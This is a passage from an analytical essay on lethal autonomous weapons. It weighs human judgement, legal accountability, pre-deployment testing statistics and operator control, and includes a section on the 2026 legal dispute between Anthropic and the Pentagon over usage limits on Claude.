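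Wood and Rebera's rule for checking whether a commander delegated too much is less convincing. They imagine a meter of judgement running from 100 to 0 and hold that anyone who has delegated should finish the day close to 0, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. But an officer who plans to finish the day that way will have little judgement left if the enemy attacks at dusk. Exhausted people are also bad at telling how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by expecting superiors to withdraw the authority to deploy from subordinates who cannot assess themselves, but the superiors may be just as tired.

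### The comparison with soldiers

Commanders also send out soldiers without being able to foresee what they will meet. Suppose the commander sends a patrol with anti-tank missiles into the same district for the same six hours, with orders to destroy enemy armour. The commander knows no more about what will happen in the fifth hour than when launching the munition, and cannot inspect a sergeant's thinking any better than the workings of a neural network. If sending the patrol is compatible with human judgement over the use of force, defenders of the munition can ask why launching it is not.

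The reply is that soldiers judge for themselves. When the patrol finds a tank beside the clinic, the sergeant can wait for it to move, radio for advice or leave it alone. The commander's ignorance matters little because someone who can see the clinic will decide. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that a commander need not foresee each attack if another person will judge it, and no one does so once the munition has been launched.

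Soldiers' judgements are not always right. Heller recounts that at Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather and decided to frighten him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant thought they should have killed him, because he could now tell his comrades where the British trenches were. Whoever was right, people on the spot had considered whether to use force against that man, which a weapon matching his outline to a target description would not have done.

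Heller argues against treating such human judgement as the safer standard, largely because of how people think under pressure. In an experiment published in 1993 by Perrin, Barnett and Walrath, trained naval officers assessed approaching aircraft in six simulated 18-minute scenarios. They gave too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, neglected how common each kind of aircraft was, and did not allow for the reliability of their sources. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller adds that armies have found few ways to train these biases out of soldiers, and thinks that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist.

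Heller still wants human judgement, but earlier, in what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". People would choose a lawful target or class of targets, and make sure the weapon can complete the mission at least as well as soldiers could. They would do both before the fighting, when they have time to reason slowly, consult others and consider alternatives. If Heller is right, the decision to deploy could involve better human judgement than a decision to fire during combat.

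This is the strongest argument in the debate for relying on deployment, but Heller does not fully account for a drawback it shares with advance control directives. Careful preparation takes time, so the information is older when the munition strikes. A tired sergeant who sees families on the northern road may make a better decision than a rested planner who does not know they are there.

Heller also infers the advantage of early decisions from general research on fast and slow thinking, and offers no measurement of how well programmers or commanders certify weapons. One of the biases in the 1993 experiment, ignoring the reliability of a source, would lead a commander to trust a manufacturer's figure too readily. More time makes that mistake easier to avoid, but only if someone can tell the commander how reliable the figure is. Not every deployment happens in the calm setting Heller has in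 mind. Wood and Rebera's commander turns to an opaque system because she is close to being overwhelmed.

### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Soldiers also answer for what they do, since a court can try them and a superior can ask them to explain, but no one can punish a munition. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* argues that this creates an accountability gap. Officers, programmers and manufacturers would probably escape criminal liability unless they clearly intended a crime. Programmers and manufacturers would probably escape civil liability as well, and victims would often lack the money or access to courts to sue anyone.

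Criminal liability depends on what each person intended or knew. A programmer who writes software to attack ambulances intends a war crime, and so does a commander who launches a weapon at them. A person acts with knowledge if aware that a crime is virtually certain to result, and recklessly if aware that one could result and goes ahead anyway. Heller notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness. Carelessness is ordinarily not enough for liability under either.

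Most of the hard cases involve people who each have part of the relevant knowledge. Heller imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of police officers. The person who activated it did not know about the flaw, but the programmer did. Heller concludes that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting, so there is no gap in criminal responsibility. That is doubtful, because aiding and abetting normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the person who activated the weapon has not. Some courts can convict a person who commits a crime through an innocent one, but the case would be weak against a programmer who knew of the flaw and did not know that anyone would send the weapon near police officers.

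The example shows how relying on makers can itself produce a gap. The programmer knows about the flaw and the commander about the police station. If nobody puts the two facts together, neither may have the knowledge that a conviction requires. A commander's sincere belief in an optimistic figure is a defence. Heller accepts that an honest mistake of fact, even a grossly negligent one, rules out a war crime.

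Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is liable for crimes by people under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Heller and most other lawyers agree that the rule applies only to human subordinates. If an operator launches the munition at a crowd, the operator's superior may be liable. If the munition mistakes a bus for a tank and no person has committed a crime, the superior is not liable under this rule, even if the superior should have known that the munition might fail.

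The rule does help when many people contributed to a crime and investigators cannot tell which of them was guilty. Heller cites a decision of the Yugoslavia tribunal in the Naser Orić case, under which prosecutors need not identify the perpetrator if they can show he belonged to a group under the accused's control. Civilian managers can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes, but only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

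Heller's main answer to the accountability gap is that the gap already exists without autonomous weapons. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank is not guilty of a war crime, and neither is the soldier's commander. Autonomous weapons would widen the gap only if they produced more of these errors. The answer works for war crimes, but accountability also includes inquiries, discipline and dismissal. An army can find out what the soldier saw and discipline the soldier for carelessness. If an autonomous weapon made the same mistake, investigators would have to divide responsibility for any carelessness among engineers, testers, trainers and the commander, each of whom may have behaved reasonably.

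A more direct reply is that knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon is itself culpable. Heller uses the term "predictable unpredictability" to argue that an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has acted unpredictably, especially in a way that broke the law, can hardly plead ignorance. This reply is persuasive when people find out about the earlier incident. They may never find out if the munition was out of contact, so operators can plead ignorance for longer in forces that investigate less.

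The number of strikes also matters. In the earlier invented example, a strike by the munition had a one in five chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. A commander who orders one strike takes a serious risk, but such a hit is far from virtually certain. A general who approves 20 strikes can be almost 99 per cent sure that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle, if the chances are independent. The general may therefore know that a civilian vehicle will be hit, even though no individual commander knows this about their own strike. Courts might still hesitate to call this a crime, since any army that fires thousands of shells also knows that a few will go astray.

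If a court convicted a commander of recklessness, that would fill the accountability gap in that case. It would also show that the commander had considered a risk and accepted it, which is a kind of judgement, though a poorly informed one.

Manufacturers are often well protected from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. The last condition encourages manufacturers to disclose failures they have found, but gives them little reason to search for more. After the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, relatives sued the United States and companies involved in building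 the ship's Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992, although the crew had decided to fire.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Victims could receive some compensation this way if their own government pursues the claim, but that would not settle whether any person can fairly be held responsible.

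### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic, a US company, told the Pentagon that its own product, Claude, was unfit for autonomous killing, although a seller's interest normally leads it to overstate what its product can do. Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce language and carry out tasks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use permitted intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

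In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto. Anthropic refused the new terms two days later. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

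The Pentagon had a serious argument for keeping operational control, since a maker does not know the mission, the enemy or the alternatives, and does not answer to voters or to the military chain of command. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote, in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If so, Anthropic would have been judging particular operations it knew little about. But the California court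 found no evidence that the company had sought operational restrictions beyond its usage policies.

Anthropic's position also combined prediction with value judgements. As Claude's maker, Anthropic is well placed to predict how often it will make mistakes in a task. But how many mistakes are too many when lives are at stake is partly a judgement about force, on which a company has no special authority. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Its warning was still better evidence than most makers' claims because Anthropic put a large contract at risk by giving it, although a reputation for caution may also have commercial value.

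The courts have so far ruled on the government's powers, but not on whether Claude is fit for autonomous warfare. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the statute. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

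In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can create a supply chain risk by shaping how its model behaves, even with good intentions. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not aimed at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on the use of its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted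 on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The dispute is mainly informative about who vouches for a system's performance, because Claude is not the kind of software that picks out vehicles for a loitering munition and Anthropic was describing the models it had in early 2026. Before each new Claude model goes into operational use, the department and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, can't see the department's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model after the department deploys it. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. The people who knew most about the model's failures therefore couldn't see how anyone was using it, and commanders would hear of their doubts only if officials passed them on.

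Both sides also treated the technology as hard to predict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They saw this as a reason to let the department exclude a vendor it did not trust. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, so changing suppliers would remove the distrusted company but leave much of the unpredictability.

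Hegseth remarked that other vendors had never raised such concerns. They may have tested less or preferred not to say, so their silence is not evidence that their models are more reliable. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. A company in that position has a reason to keep its doubts to itself. If makers stop voluntarily disclosing problems, commanders will depend even more on the department's own tests to find failures.

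## What testing before deployment can show

Tests can reveal failures that a maker did not know about or chose not to disclose. Evaluators can fly the loitering munition over a range full of vehicles and count how many it recognises, instead of relying on the company's figure. According to premise 4, even these results do not make up for what the commander cannot foresee. Whether that is right depends on how much of a real battle the tests can cover, and on whether test results give a commander the kind of knowledge needed to judge an attack.

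### What the US directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires verification, validation and realistic testing for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Verification tests whether the weapon meets its specification, and validation tests whether it does what its users need. Software that recognises all 12 models of enemy vehicle listed in its specification passes verification, but it may fail validation if the enemy mostly drives a thirteenth. In developmental tests, engineers look for faults and measure performance. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange.

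The Department of Defense also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", behaviour that nobody designed and that arises from how a system's parts interact. Testers cannot plan a test for something they have not anticipated, so in practice they have to put the weapon through many varied situations and look for anything odd. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that engineers have shown they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in later operations, so the department evidently expects the tests to miss some of it.

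If the weapon is changed after its initial operational tests, it must be tested again. Testers must check that an update has not weakened critical safety features, and they may have to retest the whole system if there is a change in how the weapon moves from one operating state to another. Officials must also monitor the environment in which forces use the weapon. A new version of the munition's recognition software would therefore need testing, and the old version might need retesting if the war moved from farmland to a snowbound town.

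The directive does not set a failure rate that a weapon must meet. It ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing such engagements to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never firing. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the parts that do, such as the munition's recognition software, the directive leaves much of the detail to guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office.

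In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training "will ensure" that these weapons function as anticipated. In the 2023 version, it wrote that they will "provide sufficient confidence" of this. The Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, found that phrase six times in the new directive and nowhere in the old one. Scharre called the new requirement softer (CNAS 2023). It is also more accurate, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in a war. But the new directive's section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that the weapons function as anticipated.

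The heads of the US combatant commands must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design and testing. If testers flew the munition only over dry farmland, sending it over a snowbound town would be hard to reconcile with this rule. A commander can comply only if someone has recorded what the tests covered. Outsiders cannot tell how well this works, because the department has said little about which weapons go through the directive's review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

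### What a legal review adds

In the legal weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The lawyers can answer the last question for a rifle from its design, but for the munition they need test results, because its software aims it. If the testers never tested it on a civilian armoured van, the lawyers have no good basis for concluding that it can distinguish one from a personnel carrier.

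A review can restrict the munition to the conditions its tests covered. For example, lawyers might approve it only for use at sea or well away from towns. US reviews also cover modifications, which matters when developers retrain the software every few months. But a review can seldom settle whether an attack would be proportionate, for the reason Schmitt and Thurnher give.

Nobody has a reliable count of the states that conduct these reviews. The treaty does not require its parties to publish the results or even announce that they have a procedure, and governments often keep their reviews secret. A state's use of an autonomous weapon is therefore poor evidence that lawyers examined it, let alone that they had good test data.

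### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the munition completes 300 test missions and never attacks the wrong object. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, but the results give an upper limit. If the munition fails in a proportion p of missions, the chance that n independent missions all go well is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is conventionally the value of p at which this chance is 5 per cent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n when p is small, or 1 per cent for 300 missions.

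The 300 test missions without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the munition's failure rate is at most 1 per cent. This confidence level means that if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 missions in a row without a failure would happen at most about one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular munition meets the limit. A single failure would raise the limit to about 4.7 divided by the number of missions, or 1.6 per cent for 300 missions. To show a failure rate of at most 0.01 per cent, the testers would need 30,000 missions without a failure, which would take more than four years at 20 flights a day.

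This calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent. If the munition ignores the same parked van 300 times on the same sunny afternoon, the testers have learned little more than they did from the first pass. Simulation makes it easy to repeat a mission, but a program that always gives the same answer for the same image will get the same result on every repeat. Replaying one street 30,000 times therefore shows no more about such a program than running it once.

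The acceptable failure rate also depends on how many munitions an army uses. A commander who launches one munition might accept a failure rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an army that launches 10,000 should expect about 100 failures, and all of them may have the same cause, because every munition runs the same software.

### When the battle differs from the tests

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials resemble the missions that follow. Suppose the munition fails in 1 per cent of missions under tested conditions and 20 per cent of missions under untested ones. If a tenth of real missions take place in untested conditions, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. That is almost three times the rate in the tests, and more than two-thirds of the failures happen in untested conditions.

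| Share of missions in untested conditions | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A tenth | 2.9% |
| Half | 10.5% |
| All | 20% |

More flights over the same range would hardly help. Even if engineers eliminated every failure in the tested conditions, the overall failure rate would fall only from 2.9 to 2 per cent. Testing some of the untested conditions would be more useful, but the testers would have to know what those conditions were. Until they do, they cannot measure the 20 per cent failure rate there.

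Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there is fog, whether snow covers the ground and whether the enemy has hung nets over its vehicles, make 1,048,576 combinations. At ten flights a day, flying each combination once would take about 287 years. But eight carefully chosen flights can cover every pairing of any two conditions, so they could expose a fault that appears whenever fog and nets occur together. They might still miss a fault that appears only when fog, nets and jammed navigation are all present, and they would give testers almost no information about how often a fault occurs.

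An enemy makes the problem worse, because it looks for the conditions in which the munition fails. An army that finds a pattern of netting that hides its tanks will put it on all of them. If the enemy worked out which conditions the testers had left out and created them in half of all missions, the failure rate in the example would rise to 10.5 per cent. The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries, and testers can play the enemy. But a real enemy has stronger motives, more time and possibly the wreckage of an unexploded munition to study.

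Software that learns from examples is especially sensitive to such differences. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not perform well on images of Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. The model's output might not reveal the problem, since it can assign as much confidence to a wrong answer as to a right one. Cummings's article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) reproduces simulator pictures of a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual positions, which a recognition program misidentifies. Cummings points out that a bus on its side is rare in everyday traffic but typical of a battlefield.

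These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often a particular weapon would fail this way. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, and a current program might well recognise the overturned bus. Better software widens the range of conditions in which the munition works, but testers still have to find out where that range ends.

### Official testing in 2025 and 2026

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983 to assess whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live operational testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". It lists safety on the test ranges, security, cost and logistics as the constraints, and counts unmanned systems among the areas where the Pentagon lacks test capability. In January 2025,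 DOT&E had already warned that the complexity of AI models "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". That month, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and several other technologies.

DOT&E wants to make up for the shortage of live tests partly with simulation, and insists that testers check a simulator's predictions against physical trials. This is sound practice, but it establishes the simulator's accuracy only in conditions that a test range can reproduce. Testers can't check whether a simulation of a crowded town under bombardment is realistic if they can't stage those conditions, although commanders may need predictions most in such places.

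The office also plans to use data from a weapon's whole life, including the maker's own tests and the use of early versions in operations. Learning from early use is sensible for a logistics program, but with the loitering munition, some of the evidence about wrongful strikes would come from ones that had already happened in operations. The munition would also be a poor source of such data, because it is out of contact when it attacks and the attack destroys it.

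A force may begin to receive an expensive weapon after only a few live firings. The AARGM-ER is a new US missile that homes in on the radars of enemy air defences. FlightGlobal reports that the military tested it three times in fiscal year 2025, against simulated air defences at the China Lake range in California, and that only one test succeeded. Two failures in three trials are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true failure rate anywhere between about 9 and 99 per cent. Engineers could investigate what had gone wrong, but the tests were too few to establish a failure rate. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, expected the initial operational tests to take place only after the missile had reached its first operational capability, planned for early in fiscal year 2027. The AARGM-ER is a guided missile and not a fully autonomous weapon, so its results do not show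 how well software tells tanks from vans.

Even a large number of tests can measure the wrong thing. CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of an AI system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. A new version of the munition's software might recognise more tanks in test photographs but waste more munitions in battle, because it also recognises tanks that burned out a week earlier.

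The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, says that DOT&E cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152 in 2025, after losing more than half its staff. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The department described this as a security measure. In mid-August, anyone who knew the reports' addresses could still open them. According to Liang, the latest Pentagon budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons function as anticipated, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could improve later tests, though it would contain only the incidents that someone noticed.

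### Certification instead of control

Heller took the idea of "meaningful human certification" from Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. Her proposal would replace meaningful human control and has two layers. In the strategic layer, a senior person decides whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions, in accordance with distinction and proportionality. In the design layer, engineers and the armed forces establish whether the weapon has better odds than a human of identifying and engaging such a target.

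Two accidents illustrate her argument. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had provided the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps. In April 1994, US fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation identified 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

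Cummings draws different conclusions about the two cases because they involved different degrees of uncertainty. The warehouse was a fixed target that planners had days or weeks to study. A Tomahawk cruise missile, which navigates by matching the ground to a stored map, can hit such a building more accurately than a pilot, so she thinks it already passes the design layer. The helicopters were moving, and the pilots had little time to identify them. She wrote in 2019 that no autonomous weapon could be relied on for such targets. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use one if it ever proved significantly better than people at identifying these targets and following the rules of engagement.

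The embassy bombing shows that the two layers catch different mistakes. The bomb went where its users had sent it, so no test of the bomb could have prevented the deaths. The error was in the strategic layer, which supports Cummings's point that the choice of target matters more than control over the final seconds. She adds that in such a case it is clear who was responsible. The bombing also shows that the strategic layer has to include real knowledge about the target.

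When a Tomahawk is fired at a warehouse, people have judged that particular attack at the strategic layer, because analysts and lawyers have considered the building. For the loitering munition, they have made a judgement only about a class of vehicles. Showing at the design layer that the munition usually recognises that class does not supply a judgement about a particular attack. Certification can therefore replace control for the Tomahawk but not for the loitering munition. Cummings accepts that only a small percentage of targets are as static and well mapped as the Tomahawk's.

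It is also harder than it looks to show that the munition is better than a human. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong object in 1 per cent of engagements. To show that the munition's rate is at most half that, testers would need 600 trials without a mistake, in conditions like those the soldiers faced, and someone would first have to measure the soldiers' rate. An overall comparison can also hide important differences. In the following invented results, the munition makes half as many mistakes as the soldiers overall but twice as many near buildings.

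| Engagements | Soldiers' mistakes | Munition's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in open country | 30 | 0 |
| 100 near buildings | 10 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 20 |

A certificate based on the bottom row would mislead a commander whose targets are in a town. Certifying the munition separately for open country and for built-up areas would help, but the same problem could arise within each category.

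Cummings concedes that nobody yet knows how to carry out the certification. She wrote that engineers cannot predict when a vision program will misidentify an object and do not know how to test for such errors. She therefore wants industry and the armed forces to bear the burden of proof, under international standards that do not yet exist, and wants manufacturers to lose their legal protection. Under a more modest proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the maker would have to document the tests performed, the training data, the known failures and the system's suitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. A commander could compare these records with conditions in the district, but they would not show that the weapon was better than a soldier.

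### The demand for proof in all circumstances

In its 2013 *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, Human Rights Watch doubted that testing could do what the US directive required. Realistic battle conditions are hard to recreate, and opponents keep changing their behaviour in ways testers can hardly predict. The organisation concluded that it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to prove beforehand that a fully autonomous weapon would protect civilians as the law requires "in all circumstances".

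No weapon could meet that standard if it were taken literally. No test has ever proved that soldiers will use a rifle lawfully in all circumstances, and armies have used rifles to commit massacres. No examination proves that a recruit will always act lawfully, either. Rejecting weapons for lack of such proof would mean rejecting nearly all of them.

Tests of a rifle need to show only that it shoots where the soldier points it, because the soldier applies the law. An autonomous munition's software selects the target, so its tests also have to cover a good part of what the soldier would have done. Testing the munition is more like testing recruits, since armies rely on training and examinations to predict how a soldier will choose targets. But a soldier can often tell when something is strange, while a program may classify the same object with full confidence.

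A reasonable standard would require evidence about the circumstances in which commanders may use the weapon, rather than "all circumstances". Testers would specify those circumstances, show that failures in them are rare enough given the harm they could do, and show that the munition reliably stops searching when those circumstances no longer apply. The directive comes fairly close to this standard by requiring "sufficient confidence" and requiring a weapon to break off an engagement it cannot complete within its limits. A munition that attacks only warships might meet the standard over the open sea. In an inhabited district, the objection of Human Rights Watch still largely holds even when limited to the permitted circumstances, because there are so many possible circumstances and the munition cannot detect all the ones that matter.

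### A perfect test

Everything so far concerns practical weaknesses in testing, which more money, better ranges and more testers could reduce. Premise 4 can also rest on the stronger claim that even a perfect test would give the commander only the weapon's average performance, not a judgement about the particular attack.

Even if testers had flown the munition thousands of times in each of the 1,048,576 combinations and given the commander the exact failure rate for every one, the commander would still have to know which combination would apply in the fifth hour. If the munition failed in 1 per cent of missions in clear air and 20 per cent in fog, the average of 2.9 per cent would describe a large number of missions as a group, but not the risk in any one of them. If fog was coming, the risk would be 20 per cent, but a commander who had not checked the forecast might quote the average in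 good faith.

Defenders can reply that all judgement relies on averages, so relying on them cannot stop a decision from counting as judgement. When an analyst reports that a building is an enemy headquarters, the commander trusts the report because such reports have usually been right. A doctor who prescribes a drug relies on trials in other patients.

The reply is correct, but the doctor also examines the patient. A trial may show that two in 100 patients react badly to a drug, and the doctor asks whether this patient has reacted to it before. The analyst likewise looked at that particular building, so both combined general knowledge with facts about the individual case. The munition's commander has general knowledge from the tests and some facts about the district, but no facts about the vehicle the munition will find. Better tests would improve only the commander's general knowledge.

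The book would also leave out much of what proportionality requires. Testers normally record a success when the munition hits a real tank, even if the tank is beside a clinic. They could instead ask experienced officers and lawyers to decide in advance which test scenes the munition should not attack, and then count how often it held back. This would improve the tests and might prevent the worst attacks. But the officers would have to assume some value for destroying each tank, and no one on the range can know what that value will be in a real battle.

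How far a good test result can justify a launch depends on how the weapon is used. For a missile fired at a warehouse that analysts have studied, or a gun that shoots down rockets over the sea, people know the relevant facts about the target before the weapon acts, and a good test result supplies most of the remaining information they need. For a munition that searches a district, a test result is more useful as a reason not to launch. If it reveals a failure that something in the search area is likely to cause, the commander can call off the mission for that reason alone. A good result is not enough to justify the launch, because the commander also needs to know who and what is in the district, and tests done elsewhere cannot show that.

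## What human control during operations adds

An operator with a video link to the loitering munition could see who is standing beside the vehicle it has just found, which no test can show. If the operator could also call off the munition, a person could judge that particular strike. How much this adds depends on what operators can do that nobody could have done earlier, and on how well they do it in combat.

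### What a person can do after launch

On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the crew of a US F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected an enemy radar. An officer in the crew steered it using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the story to separate three human jobs: guiding the weapon, deciding whether force is justified, and stepping in when something has gone wrong. He thinks software can take over the first much more easily than the other two.

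The planners of that strike had relied on bad information, which only someone watching the target could correct. Three weeks later, the bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade were also sent to the wrong coordinates, but nobody diverted them.

An operator can also notice what has changed since launch. A tank's crew may climb out to surrender, children may walk into the yard next to it, or news of a ceasefire may come over the radio. Sometimes a person doubts a report because it makes no sense. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would probably involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds.

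Additional Protocol I creates a duty to act on such facts. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must be "cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Unlike Article 57(2)(a), which applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, this rule does not specify who must act, so it can also bind a pilot or operator who only carries the attack out.

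Defenders of the munition can argue that nothing becomes apparent to a commander who is not watching, so the commander does not breach the duty during the six-hour flight, just as a gunner does not breach it while a shell is in the air. That may be the correct reading of this clause, but Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose a weapon. A commander who could send a munition with a working link but sends one without it gives up the ability to cancel the attack and needs a good reason for doing so.

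An operator deciding whether to cancel an attack may have to reassess proportionality, because both the military advantage and the expected harm may have changed. A tank that blocked the army's advance at ten may matter little by three if the army has gone round it, and two families may have taken shelter in the house next door. The operator could learn about the advance from headquarters and about the families from the video. Even software that could count the people next door would need a communications link to learn about the advance.

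### One fault in many weapons

People in control can also stop an error from recurring. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do between going wrong and being corrected. It depends on the warhead, the number of shots, the area the weapon can reach and the delay before anyone intervenes.

He compares two weapons that attack radars. The US HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has in mind, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault in their target recognition, the Harpy would be more likely to find and attack the wrong object. Each can make only one such mistake, because it destroys itself when it attacks. A reusable drone with the same fault and several missiles could keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of missiles.

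The number of identical weapons also matters, because copies of a program are likely to share any flaw. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Suppose an army launches ten munitions an hour, all running an update that misidentifies ambulances as personnel carriers, and the first wrong strike comes an hour after the first launch. An operator who sees the strike and can recall the other munitions may limit the damage to one ambulance. If the operator sees the strike but cannot recall them, nine munitions are still searching with the same fault. If nobody finds out until a reconnaissance flight six hours later, the army will have launched about 70.

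Stopping a repeated error requires less of a person than judging every strike. They don't need to see any target before the munition hits it, and they can step in an hour late and still prevent most of the harm. The army could even do this without a radio link, by launching ten munitions and checking the results before launching more. US stock exchanges have comparable "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre points out that a war has no regulator to impose such pauses, so armed forces have to build in their own.

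### Patriot in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's display had shown an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot computer's criteria for classifying these missiles were very broad because they covered the many available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land fitted them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the crew did not know about.

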